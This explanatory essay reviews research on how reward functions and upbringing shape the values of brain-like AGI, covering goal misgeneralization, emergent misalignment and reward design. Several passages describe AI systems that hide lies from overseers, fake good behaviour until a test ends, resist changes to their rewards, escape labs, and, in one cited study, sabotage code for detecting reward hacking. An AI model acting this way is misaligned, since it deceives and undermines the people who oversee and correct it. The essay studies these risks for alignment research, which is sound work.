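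Someone who thought only about color and shape would have missed this possibility. The agents also shared the same training procedure and differed only in their random seed, a number that determined the network's starting weights and which mazes it saw. Out of 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Researchers who trained only 100 agents would probably not have seen one like it.

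Ramanauskas and Şimşek acknowledge that a richer environment might make such arbitrary differences less common. But more capable agents can also confuse goals that are harder to tell apart. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of engineers who train an agent to judge whether code is correct. Even if all their labels are right, the agent could learn to predict either the correct label or the label an engineer would give. The difference wouldn't show until someone wrote faulty code that could fool an engineer. Similarly, an AGI that earned rewards for helping people could learn to care about their welfare or only about their gratitude.

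### The order of experience

Two agents can have the same experiences in a different order and end up with different values. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in mazes to reach one kind of object, such as a red cross. They then trained copies of these agents to reach another kind. They tested the agents' preferences by putting two objects in a maze and recording which one each agent reached first.

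Brown and Young tested 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects. Nothing in the training required the agents to have consistent preferences between objects they hadn't been trained to reach, but their preferences were mostly consistent. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score, much like a chess rating. Scores based on three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

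The agents also kept valuing features from their first goal after learning a second goal that lacked them. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an agent values an object by adding up the values of its features. Training on an object increases the values of its features until their total reaches a fixed level. In a simplified version, suppose that level is 4, every value starts at 0, and each increase is split equally between color and shape:

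1. The agent trains on a red cross. Red and cross both rise to 2.
2. It then trains on a black cross, which is already worth 2 because of its shape.
3. The total needs to rise by only 2 more, so black rises to 1 and cross rises to 3.

| Order of training | Value of red | Value of black | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross, then black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Black cross, then red cross | 1 | 2 | 3 |

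Both agents learned to reach the same two objects, but given a choice between a red ring and a black ring, each would choose the color it had trained on first. Each agent already valued crosses when it began training on the second one, so it learned less about the second color. Brown and Young saw the same kind of effect in their real agents. Those agents also learned to value some features more readily than others, and shape usually mattered more than color.

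The order of training had only a small effect overall. A version of Brown and Young's model that ignored order predicted the agents' choices nearly as well as the full model. Using only what it had learned from agents with one round of training, the full model could also predict the preferences of agents with two. This is encouraging because it means that values can depend on an agent's history and still be fairly predictable to someone who knows that history. However, Brown and Young used only one random seed for each sequence of training, so they couldn't tell how much luck mattered. Their model also relied on data from many similar agents, which might be too expensive to collect for an AGI.

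A brain-like AGI would keep learning after deployment. Its developers could choose the order of its early lessons, but users and chance would determine much of what it learned later. Copies of the same AGI could gradually develop different values if they worked in different places.

Later training can also have much broader effects than its designers intended. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a language model further on insecure computer code can make it behave badly in areas unrelated to code. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that the bad behavior was strongest on questions that the original model represented similarly to the new training examples, so they dispute the popular explanation that the model takes on an evil persona. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found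 that the effect was uneven and that a model's internal activity before the extra training helped predict it. Superficial details such as the length of answers can matter too. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on bad financial advice, and it seemed to recover after about 40 examples of good advice and then resist more bad advice. But the good answers were longer, and once the researchers made the lengths similar, bad advice could corrupt the model again. These results may not carry over to a brain-like AGI, because language models have already learned from text to imitate both good and bad people. A little training may be enough to change which behavior they produce, whereas a brain-like AGI would also need a motive to behave badly.

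### When concepts change

A girl who loves animals and sausages may one day learn that sausages are made from pigs. Her reward function hasn't changed, and sausages still taste the same, but two things she values are now in conflict. One child might give up meat, while another might decide that pigs don't matter very much.

An AGI's understanding of the world could change much more than this. Suppose it has learned to value letting people make their own choices, and later learns enough psychology to predict how the wording of a question will affect someone's answer. It then has to decide whether an answer still counts as the person's own choice if the AGI could have changed it by asking differently. Its past rewards don't settle this, because it couldn't make such predictions when it received them.

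Programmers couldn't avoid the problem by giving the AGI the right values at the start, because it wouldn't have the necessary concepts yet. It would have to learn about the world first, with whatever motives its early rewards had produced. In *Reward Is Not Enough*, Byrnes worries about a period he calls the "Fraught Valley", when the AGI is clever enough to interfere with attempts to correct its motives but doesn't yet want them corrected.

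If an AGI stopped learning when its developers released it, they could at least test the concepts it had at that point. An AGI that kept learning could pass all their tests and then make a discovery that changed how it understood the things it valued. If it was better at science than people, its developers might not know about the discovery.

### Agents that change their own rewards

People who avoid an addictive drug are rejecting something their reward function would score highly, and some also change how rewarding the drug is. Byrnes gives the examples of an alcoholic who takes disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and an opioid addict who takes naltrexone, which blocks the effects of opioids. He describes them as essentially editing their own reward functions to match their value functions.

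A person who avoids a drug that would make her stop caring about her family seems admirable because we sympathize with her. Byrnes suggests looking at such a case instead from the position of a programmer who wrote the reward function and expected it to determine what the agent wanted. Suppose an AGI has become devoted to a research project, and its programmers plan to change its rewards so that it loses interest. The AGI would have the same sort of reason to prevent the change as the person has to avoid the drug.

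An agent could also pursue the reward by any means available, rather than protect its current values. For example, an AGI that wanted good ratings from people might threaten them to get those ratings, or take control of the reward signal itself. Byrnes classifies this as specification gaming. Whether an AGI protected its current values or seized the reward would depend on what it already cared about when it became able to do either. Its programmers would therefore need to predict its values before they could predict what it would do to its rewards.

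Continued learning normally helps correct mistakes. If the CoinRun agent had kept training with the coin in random places, it would probably have learned to go for the coin. But Byrnes points out that correction comes too late if the agent has already edited its reward function or escaped from the lab. An AGI that learned on the job might also discover how to do these things only after its developers had finished testing it.

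An AGI could also keep learning bad lessons. Each time it broke a rule without being caught, it would get the benefits without the punishment. Byrnes expects this would gradually teach it that breaking rules is good as long as nobody finds out.

### Yudkowsky and Soares on evolution

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw a much more pessimistic conclusion in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For". Their main evidence is human evolution, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

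1. Natural selection favored ancestors who passed on their genes.
2. It didn't give them a desire to pass on their genes. It gave them desires that usually had that effect, such as a taste for sweet, energy-rich food.
3. People later used technology to satisfy these desires in ways that did nothing for their genes, such as by inventing calorie-free sweeteners and contraception.
4. An observer of our distant ancestors could hardly have predicted this.
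5. AI companies also select for good results without understanding the preferences that form inside their systems.
6. A powerful AI will therefore probably have strange preferences that nobody predicted, and satisfying them will leave no room for us.

Langosco and colleagues make a more modest version of the comparison. They note that people care more about things like food and love than about having as many descendants as possible, and that an agent with limited experience or computing power often does better pursuing a simpler goal. An animal that looks for food when it's hungry will probably leave more descendants than one that tries to calculate how to have them.

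The sweetener isn't a good example of goal misgeneralization, though. People's reward functions reward sweetness, so a person who enjoys an artificial sweetener has learned to like something her reward function rewards. If we think of evolution as a designer who wanted her to pass on her genes, it wrote the wrong reward function. The example is therefore better evidence that reward functions are hard to write than that learned values are hard to predict from a given reward function.

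Quintin Pope criticized the evolutionary comparison in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), two years before the book came out. He argued that each person learns from rewards throughout her own life, so ancient and modern people are more like the results of separate training runs than like one model trained in the ancestral environment and deployed in the modern one. A modern child likes ice cream because she has eaten it and found it rewarding, an experience her ancestors never had.

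Pope therefore thinks we should compare an AI's training with what a person learns in one lifetime. He and Alex Turner argued in 2022 that human lifetimes give us billions of examples of how a learner acquires values, whereas human evolution is only one example. Human values vary a lot, but within limits. Almost everyone comes to care about some other people, for instance, and nobody's main aim is to fill the universe with paper clips.

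Byrnes also distinguishes evolution from learning within a lifetime. In *Reward Is Not Enough*, he expects an AGI to use reinforcement learning as it thinks and acts, as he believes people do. He thinks AGI is less likely to come from a process like evolution, in which reinforcement learning only shapes the program from outside.

Pope's comparison fits a brain-like AGI better, because the AGI's programmers could reward particular actions during its life and change the rewards if they didn't like the results. Evolution couldn't do either of these things. It also couldn't have rewarded our ancestors for caring about their genes, because they had no concept of genes.

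But the comparison with a human lifetime is only partly reassuring. The person who avoids an addictive drug learned to do so within her lifetime, and her values still differ from her reward function. The limits on human values probably also depend on what people share, including social instincts and many years of living with other people. Even so, twins who grow up together often turn out differently. An AGI with different rewards and a different upbringing might have values well outside the human range.

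Yudkowsky and Soares could also make their case without evolution, because CoinRun shows that an agent can learn the wrong goal from correct rewards. But once researchers saw what the agent did, they could explain it, and adding a small amount of variety to its training greatly reduced the problem. Brown and Young could even predict much of what their agents would prefer. These results count against the idea that the relationship between training and values is always too complicated to understand. However, they come from tiny agents in simple games, so they can't show that an AGI's values would be equally predictable.

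### How predictable is predictable enough?

The programmers of an AGI would need to be confident of a few things, such as that it wouldn't kill people or stop them from correcting it, even in situations it had never faced before. They wouldn't need to predict details such as its taste in music. Parents can't predict what a newborn will care about at forty either, and they don't usually think of this as dangerous.

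An AGI could also learn the wrong goal without causing a disaster. One that cared slightly too much about tidiness, for example, might be annoying but safe. In 2022, Joar Skalse and colleagues called an imperfect reward function "hackable" if it could ever favor the worse of two ways of behaving. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that we can't tell from this whether an agent trained on that reward function will do good, harm or something catastrophic.

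How much it matters that an AGI's values are hard to predict depends partly on how much power the AGI has. People with terrible values usually do limited damage because others can stop them, and an AGI that couldn't do much without human help would be limited in the same way. If the AGI could overpower everyone, a small chance of terrible values would matter much more.

Developers can also copy an AGI, so a single training run could produce many dangerous AGIs. Suppose that one training run in 500 produces an AGI with dangerous goals. If developers trained 500 AGIs separately, they would expect about one to be dangerous, and the others might be able to stop it. If they trained one AGI and made 500 copies, there would be a 1 in 500 chance that all of them started out dangerous. The expected number of dangerous AGIs is the same in both cases, but if the copied AGI were dangerous, there would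 be no safe ones to stop it.

Programmers could test an AGI's values after training instead of trying to predict them, but they might not think of the right test. Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to find out what their agent had learned, but they first had to suspect that the coin's position mattered. It would also be too dangerous to give an AGI the power to take over just to see whether it would, and a sufficiently clever AGI might recognize a simulation and behave well until it ended.

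## How reliably could reward signals and training experience steer learned values?

The programmers of a brain-like AGI could write its entire reward function, choose its early experiences, and start again if they disliked the result. Parents can't choose a child's innate drives, and they control only part of what happens to her. In a talk for the research group EleutherAI, Byrnes used the chess program AlphaZero to show how much the reward function matters. AlphaZero gets very good at winning because it is rewarded for winning, and it would get very good at losing if it were rewarded for that instead. However, nobody knows how to write a rule that recognizes kindness, as programmers can for checkmate.

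### Searching for a good reward function

Programmers might not have to write the rule themselves. In 1991, David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated a world in which agents had to find plants and avoid carnivores. Each agent inherited two small neural networks. One scored the agent's situation by a rule that stayed fixed throughout the agent's life. The other chose actions and learned from the scores, becoming more likely to repeat a move if the score rose afterward. Successful agents reproduced, and mutations changed the networks their offspring inherited. Populations that could both evolve and learn survived better than populations that could do only one.

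Natural selection had produced scoring rules that taught agents to seek out plants. When Ackley and Littman ran one successful population for much longer, later generations were born with a tendency to approach plants and no longer had to learn it. The genes that gave plants a good score began to vary, because selection favored eating and maintained the reward only while the reward affected how much the agents ate.

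Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto turned this idea into a definition in 2009. Suppose a designer can measure how well an agent's whole life went, and call that measure fitness, F. The best reward function is the one that maximizes

E[F(h)]

where h is the life history of an agent that learns from that reward function, and E means the average over the environments the agent might face.

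In one experiment, fitness depended only on eating, and the food was in boxes. In one version, no food appeared until halfway through the agent's life. The best reward function still rewarded opening boxes, because agents that had formed the habit could eat as soon as the food arrived. In another experiment, agents could eat only when they weren't thirsty, and the best reward functions took account of thirst even though the fitness measure didn't.

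The best reward function may therefore look quite different from the designer's goal, and a search can find it without anyone understanding why it works. For an AGI, though, F would have to measure something like whether the AGI cares about people, even when it could get away with not caring. Programmers who could measure that reliably would already have solved much of the problem.

People also make predictable mistakes when they design rewards by trial and error. In 2023, Serena Booth and colleagues asked people with experience in reinforcement learning to write rewards for the task with food and water. Some participants settled on rewards that suited their learning algorithm but worked less well with other algorithms. They also tended to score each situation by how good it looked, without accounting for how rewards add up over time. For example, a designer might give an agent a point for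 each step it is hungry but not thirsty, because it is then closer to being able to eat, but the agent could collect those points forever by standing next to the water.

### Making one agent's hunger matter to another

Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man (2024) tried building concern for others into the reward. Each agent had an internal state to keep in balance, much as an animal must maintain its energy, and was rewarded according to how well it did so. Some agents could observe their partner's internal state, which Yoshida and Man call cognitive empathy. For other agents, the partner's distress directly affected their own state, which they call affective empathy. In three simple environments, agents learned to help their partner only when they had affective empathy.

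An example with invented numbers shows why sharing can depend on how strongly an agent feels its partner's distress. Suppose an agent's distress is the square of the number of units of food it lacks. One agent lacks 1 unit and its partner lacks 3, so their distress is 1 and 9. The first agent finds a unit of food. If it eats the food, its own distress falls by 1. If it gives the food away, its partner's distress falls from 9 to 4, a drop of 5. An agent that feels a fraction w of its partner's distress gets 5w of relief from giving and 1 from eating, so it will share if w is more than 0.2. If w is 0, it will keep the food, however accurately it observes its partner's hunger.

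The experiment is useful because the agents had to learn to help, but a reward that includes the partner's distress comes close to rewarding help directly. Such a reward can also favor cutting the connection to the partner over helping. If w is 0.5, giving the food away relieves 2.5 units of distress, while cutting the connection would relieve 4.5. Yoshida and Man's agents couldn't cut the connection, but an AGI might do so by changing its own code or by making sure it never found out how people were doing.

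In a 2025 follow-up, the agents had to infer their partner's state from its outward expressions. They assumed their partner was built similarly and worked backward from how their own internal states produced expressions. An AGI without a human body couldn't safely make the same assumption about people.

### Designed goals or human-like instincts

In his talk, Byrnes considered what future programmers might put in an AGI's Steering Subsystem. He expects them to include curiosity, because an agent without it may never learn much. However, a curious AGI might prefer satisfying its curiosity to doing what people want. He doesn't expect programmers to include social instincts by default, since somebody would have to work out how those instincts function and then persuade the programmers to add them.

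*Two paths forward*, a post in his series that he last revised in January 2026, describes two routes to an AGI with good values. On the "controlled AGI" route, programmers decide what the AGI should want, such as to design a better solar cell without catastrophic side effects. They then try to make it want that, using rewards, tools for reading its internal activity, and anything else that works. On the "social-instinct AGI" route, they copy the innate drives behind human compassion and morality, preferably without the ones behind spite and lust for power. The AGI then forms its own goals, and the programmers' confidence in those goals comes from understanding the process that produced them.

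Byrnes recommends working on both controlled AGI and AGI with human-like social instincts, partly because programmers could combine them. He is somewhat more optimistic about social instincts, since people show that such instincts can lead to altruism, whereas nature contains no example of a controlled AGI. But he expects researchers to copy the instincts imperfectly. He suggests they might realistically hope to understand the 20% of the circuitry that accounts for 80% of human social behavior.

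The argument for safety is weaker if the AGI is an imperfect copy of a human. If an AGI were like a human in every respect, we could predict its behavior by looking at people. To predict the behavior of an AGI with a partial set of instincts, ten times as many virtual neurons and no human childhood, we would need a detailed theory of how instincts and experience combine to produce morality, which nobody has yet.

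In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes considers having programmers permanently set the friend-or-enemy signal in his account of sympathy to "friend", so that the AGI would never enjoy anyone's suffering. However, he thinks people understand each other's emotions partly by briefly simulating them, so an AGI that had never felt spite might be worse at recognizing it.

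Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward could also each go wrong on their own. An AGI that only wanted people to feel good might put everyone on heroin drips. One that wanted immediate approval would flatter people, and one that wanted their eventual approval might brainwash them. Byrnes hopes that the desire for approval can develop into pride in being honest and respecting other people's wishes, which would limit what the AGI did to make everyone happy, but he has no method for getting the balance right.

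In December 2025 he called on researchers to build a field of reward function design to find rewards that don't produce ruthless, power-seeking agents. His accompanying piece, *Reward Function Design*, offers five ways of thinking about the problem, but he says he doesn't yet know how to combine them into a single account.

### Don't lie, or don't get caught

Most reward functions in current research are what Byrnes calls behaviorist, meaning they don't depend on what the agent is thinking. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he argues that all behaviorist reward functions will eventually produce AIs that pretend to be docile while looking for chances to do something terrible. His main reason is that programmers can punish only the lies they detect, so a penalty for lying is indistinguishable from a penalty for getting caught.

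Suppose an AGI gains 1 point for a successful lie and loses 9 for a detected one. If the chance of detection is p, the average reward for lying is (1 − p) − 9p, or 1 − 10p. The table compares this with the average reward under a 99-point penalty, which is 1 − 100p.

| Chance of detection | Average reward with a penalty of 9 | Average reward with a penalty of 99 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −4 | −49 |
| 5% | +0.5 | −4 |
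| 0.5% | +0.95 | +0.5 |
| 0% | +1 | +1 |

A larger penalty for lying deters more lies, but it can't deter lies that nobody will detect, and a more capable AGI would find more of those.

Byrnes contrasts this with how he would react if a supernatural being offered him a button that would destroy a planet of happy aliens, too far away ever to affect him, and get his spouse a bubble tea. Nobody would ever know. He wouldn't press it, because the thought of the aliens suffering is itself unpleasant. His reward function responds to his beliefs about their suffering, so he would incur the penalty even without witnesses.

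Programmers could try something similar by basing an AGI's rewards partly on its thoughts, such as by using a detector for an intention to deceive. But a detector can make mistakes too, and the AGI might learn to deceive people through thoughts that the detector misses. Rewards based on thoughts also aren't safe in general. Curiosity, for example, depends on what an agent is thinking, and Byrnes says in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) that it makes the problem worse.

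More optimistically, punishing most lies might produce a general dislike of lying. The agent that ran past the coin in CoinRun shows that learners don't always discover exactly what their rewards depend on, and here that could help. An AGI that avoided all lies would miss only the small gains from undetectable ones. Byrnes doubts that an AGI would learn to avoid all lies first. He argues that avoiding getting caught is no harder to learn than avoiding deception, and is more directly connected to people's reactions, because people get annoyed when they notice a lie. He may well be right about a system that learns entirely from people's reactions. His argument applies less clearly to a system that has other reasons to be honest, such as a reward for being understood.

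Another reply is that overseers could improve along with the AGI. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, Byrnes had assumed that an AGI would eventually outwit them. A reader objected that a trustworthy human could oversee a slightly more capable AI, which would help oversee the next one, and so on. Byrnes accepted this as a valid reply to his original post and revised it, although he rejects the approach for other reasons. Mistakes could also build up along the chain. If each of 20 successors had a 99% chance of being as trustworthy as its overseer, the chance that they all were would be about 82%.

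One commenter on *Reward Function Design* suggested that an agent could treat reward as evidence about what is valuable, much as it treats sight as evidence about the world. An agent that suspected its rewards were misleading would have a reason to avoid irreversible actions. The idea is attractive, but someone would still have to program the agent with a view about what its rewards are evidence of.

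### Should an AGI's desires stop changing?

Byrnes describes learning from reward as "sculpting" an agent's desires. If the learning continues, the desires fit the reward function more and more closely, including its errors. He calls this over-sculpting. Programmers could stop the learning, but the AGI would then keep whatever desires it had at the time, which he calls under-sculpting.

The lying example shows how stopping could help. Suppose a young AGI can tell only clumsy lies, with a 50% chance of detection and a penalty of 9, so it comes to value lying at −4. Later it becomes able to tell careful lies, which bring an average reward of +0.5. It dislikes lying but occasionally tries it anyway, and its learning rate is 0.1. After n careful lies, its estimate will on average be

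0.5 − 4.5 × 0.9ⁿ

After 10 lies the estimate has risen to about −1.1, and after 21 it is slightly positive. If the programmers had stopped the learning before the AGI could tell careful lies, the estimate would have stayed at −4.

But stopping the learning also preserves bad lessons. If the AGI's first few lies had been kind ones that pleased people, it might have valued lying at +2 when the learning stopped. Byrnes considers this dependence on early accidents a fairly minor problem because people could still make some guesses about the result.

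He worries more about changing concepts. An AGI with a fixed dislike of lying might invent a way to give everyone a false belief using only true sentences, and it would then have to decide whether that was a lie. A person could think about it from several angles and notice that it felt wrong. Without human-like social instincts, the AGI would have no such reaction and might decide almost at random.

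This also creates a problem for a plan Byrnes once proposed, in which programmers would find the concept of human flourishing in an AGI's world-model, mark it as extremely valuable, and prevent later learning from weakening it. He now thinks the plan seems more promising than it is because "flourishing" is largely a synonym for "good". People consult their own moral feelings when they ask whether some strange future would count as flourishing, so the concept seems to give the right answers, but the AGI would have only the associations it had learned.

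One commenter on the post thought Byrnes underestimated culture. Hardly anyone before the eighteenth century had utilitarian intuitions, for example, and many people lived alongside slaves without objecting to slavery. Some modern people feel strongly about distant strangers because they have absorbed and reasoned about ideas that human instincts alone never produced. The commenter also pointed out that Claude, Anthropic's language model, can reason in detail about unfamiliar moral situations. Byrnes anticipates a similar argument in the post and replies that internet text is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so these situations may be less unfamiliar than they seem.

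The historical examples are good evidence that instincts don't fix people's values in advance. They are weaker evidence that culture could shape the values of a learner without social instincts, because the people who changed their minds about slavery could already feel sympathy.

Programmers could restrict some kinds of learning more than others. For example, they could let an AGI keep learning about food and furniture, but allow its feelings about honesty to change only when a reliable person had checked what happened. Human brains may do something similar, if Byrnes is right that they adjust their reactions to other people mainly when those people are present. Restricting learning in this way could reduce the damage from undetected lies, but it wouldn't determine how the AGI would judge a new kind of deception.

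Byrnes has since changed his mind about part of this. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he says he had exaggerated the connection between stopping updates and being nice. Stopping updates produces things like phobias. In the example of the aliens, the important point is that the reward depends on the right thing, a belief about whether they are happy. If forced to choose, he now mostly favors letting desires keep changing, as people's do, and trusting the AGI to look ahead and protect the values it considers important. That could work if its values were already good by the time it could protect them.

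### Bringing up an AGI

In *Two paths forward*, Byrnes notes that people have tried raising wolves and chimpanzees in loving families, sometimes with gruesome results. This is his reply to many people's first suggestion, which is to raise the AGI the same way. He quotes an old post by Yudkowsky, who argued that children respond to kind parents because evolution built that response into them, and that an AI that only wanted paper clips would still want them after a happy childhood.

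David Jilk and colleagues proposed a more careful version of this idea in 2017. They would first work out how human social instincts function and install them in the AGI, and only then give it a family. Byrnes thinks this would probably work as an upbringing, but he doubts it is necessary or practical.

Byrnes also doubts that childhood would have a lasting effect. A brain-like AGI keeps learning, so its training eventually includes the real world, which programmers can't redesign. Parents often shape how a child behaves at home, only to see her live quite differently after she moves to another city. He starts by assuming that an AGI would likewise settle into whatever suited its reward function and surroundings as an adult. He allows for exceptions, because an AGI might do something irreversible or lock in its childhood desires before the real world had much time to change them.

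Extreme childhoods have lasting effects. In the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, researchers randomly assigned 136 young children from Romanian institutions to foster families or to usual care, which for most meant staying in an institution. The foster children were more likely to form secure attachments, especially if they moved before age two. At about age 12, boys in the foster group were less callous and unemotional than boys in the usual-care group, but the researchers found no such effect in girls.

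This evidence is especially valuable because the assignment was random, so genes can't explain the difference. Twin studies find that shared homes have only a small effect, but they mostly compare ordinary families, so the two findings are compatible. An AGI's childhood could be further from normal than any in the Bucharest study, so its programmers shouldn't assume that upbringing would matter as little as it seems to in ordinary families.

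Programmers would have to choose the AGI's curriculum, its companions, and when it encountered each of them. A varied curriculum can separate the intended goal from features that happen to accompany it, as moving the coin did in CoinRun. Programmers would want that variety early, before the AGI could resist correction. Companions matter too, as the rams raised by goats show, but that effect depends on an innate tendency to learn from whoever is around.

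Relying on human companions would slow down an AGI's training. Byrnes estimates that computers might run a brain-like learner 1,000 times faster than a brain, although he is very unsure of the figure. At that speed, the AGI could get 20 years of experience in about a week. If its upbringing also required 5,000 hours of conversation with people, the conversations alone would take almost seven months. Ten copies could talk to different people at once and pool what they learned, cutting the time to about three weeks, but a competitor that skipped the conversations would still finish first.

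Byrnes therefore wonders whether an AGI could learn most of its social lessons by watching videos, which programmers can speed up. He thinks people in Western countries overestimate how much children learn from explicit teaching, compared with watching others. Programmers could label which people in the videos deserve admiration and adjust the AGI's feelings about them accordingly, whereas a parent can only hope that a teenager admires the right classmates. Byrnes says he doesn't know whether this would work. An AGI that only watched might learn how kind people behave without ever finding out how it would act when being kind required a sacrifice.

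### Raising agents in a closed world

Jacob Cannell proposed a way to provide that experience in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022). He would raise brain-like agents together in simulated worlds without telling them the worlds were simulated. Nothing they could read or observe would reveal that computers or human programmers existed. Researchers would watch how the agents treated one another, keep the designs that produced altruistic agents, and test improved versions.

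Cannell wants the agents to learn what others value and help them get it. When an agent can't tell what someone values, it could aim to empower them by increasing their ability to achieve whatever goals they might have. Having more options is useful to people with very different goals, so this might be a reasonable guide until the agent better understands what the person values.

The main advantage of a closed world is that researchers could give an agent the chance to become a tyrant and see whether it did. They could also raise the same design hundreds of times with different companions. An agent that didn't suspect it was being tested would have no reason to fake good behavior.

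However, a very intelligent agent might notice flaws in the simulation. An agent useful enough to release would also have to learn about computers, people and its own origins. It would then discover that its friends were programs and that strangers had controlled its whole life. Researchers couldn't be sure that loyalty to simulated villagers would turn into concern for human beings, and the agent's values might change most just as it left the simulation, where they could safely watch it. Byrnes thinks tests in closed environments could provide useful evidence but doubts they would be enough.

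### Rewarding good motives early

Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) shows how someone might use shard theory to choose an AI's values. He imagines training an AI to care about diamonds, a simple test case because it is fairly clear what counts as one. Rewarding the AI for approaching diamonds in many settings would strengthen any thoughts about diamonds that had led it there. As it became more capable, it would use its new abilities to get diamonds. Eventually it would understand that some experiences could weaken this motive, and would avoid them.

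On this plan, the reward function would only have to work until the AI could protect its own values, not in every possible situation. But the AI would also protect a mistaken value, such as a love of anything that sparkles rather than of diamonds, so the programmers would have to discover the mistake before the AI could protect it. Mistakes about honesty would be especially hard to discover, because a good imitation of honesty is much harder to detect than a glass diamond.

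Shard theory implies that the thoughts behind a rewarded action matter as much as the action. Ariana Azarbal, Turner and colleagues found evidence of this in a language model in 2025. They encouraged the model to cheat on its tasks, discarded every answer in which it did, and trained it on the honest answers with the encouragement removed. The trained model cheated more than before. In the honest answers, the model had often reasoned about cheating, and the researchers concluded that training had strengthened this reasoning along with the good behavior.

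Variety in training may also have a drawback. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to compare an agent that thinks about how to get reward with one that does things that happen to earn it. Thinking about reward can help in every kind of task, whereas a particular habit may help in only a few. In the model, training on more diverse tasks therefore makes reward-seeking more likely to become dominant, even if it was very rare at first. This hypothesis has not yet been tested directly on a brain-like agent. If it holds, the variety that stops an agent from confusing a coin with a wall could also lead it to value reward itself.

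### Changing what cheating means

A team at Anthropic led by Monte MacDiarmid found that how an action is framed during training can affect how much learning one bad behavior leads to others. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), they gave a language model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where those tricks worked. One trick was to end the program early with a signal that every test had passed. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other ways. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

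The researchers then repeated the training with a line in the instructions that presented cheating as acceptable. The model still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks, but its other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. The researchers suggest that the model had learned from ordinary text to associate cheating with other kinds of bad behavior, and that permitting cheating weakened this association. Similarly, someone who bluffs at poker every week doesn't usually conclude that she is a liar.

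These results concern only language models, in which one line of text can change what an action implies about the character the model is playing. A brain-like AGI might respond similarly if it had read about cheats and cared what sort of person it was, but if it just liked the points it got from cheating, permission to cheat might make no difference. The reframing also did not stop the cheating itself, and cheating would be a serious problem in an AGI whose reward function had errors.

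### What a fair test would need

Researchers can nearly always explain an agent's values after seeing how it behaves. To find out whether they can steer those values, they would need to predict them first. A fair test might go like this:

1. Build brain-like agents with several reward functions, such as one without social rewards, one that couples an agent's state to its companions', and one that punishes detected lies.
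2. Raise agents with each reward function in several upbringings that differ in curriculum, companions and timing.
3. Repeat every combination with many random seeds.
4. Let researchers study some of the agents, then write down how the rest will behave. Include some combinations of reward and upbringing that they have never seen.
5. Have a separate team invent new situations after the predictions are final. Some should let an agent lie safely, gain power over others or learn something that changes what its concepts mean.
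6. Compare the predictions with what the agents do when good behavior costs them something, and ignore what they say about themselves.

The scoring would need to account for how common the predicted behavior is. Suppose researchers predict whether an agent will keep a promise it would benefit from breaking. The Brier score, a common measure for forecasts, is the square of the difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the agent keeps the promise and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If 90% of agents keep their promises, someone who predicts 90% every time will average 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09 without knowing anything about how rewards or upbringing affect them. Researchers who claimed to understand those effects would have to score below 0.09.

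Detecting rare failures requires many more seeds than researchers usually run. Among 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem while still navigating well. An experiment with 4 reward functions, 5 upbringings and 50 seeds for each combination would train 1,000 agents. If only one combination produced a particular failure, at a rate of 1 in 512, its 50 seeds would give only about a 9% chance of seeing it. Even if all 1,000 agents behaved well, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%.

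Comparing the combinations would also show whether rewards, upbringing or both mattered. If agents with the same reward function ended up alike regardless of upbringing, programmers should concentrate on rewards. If a kind upbringing worked only with coupled rewards, they would need both. If agents with the same rewards and upbringing still differed widely, programmers couldn't rely on either without a way to inspect each agent afterward.

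Researchers would have to let the agents keep learning, test them again months later, and repeat the experiment with more capable agents, including some that can alter their own rewards. Predictions that stayed accurate as the agents improved would be much better evidence than perfect predictions about simple agents. Nobody has yet run such a test on anything close to a brain-like AGI.
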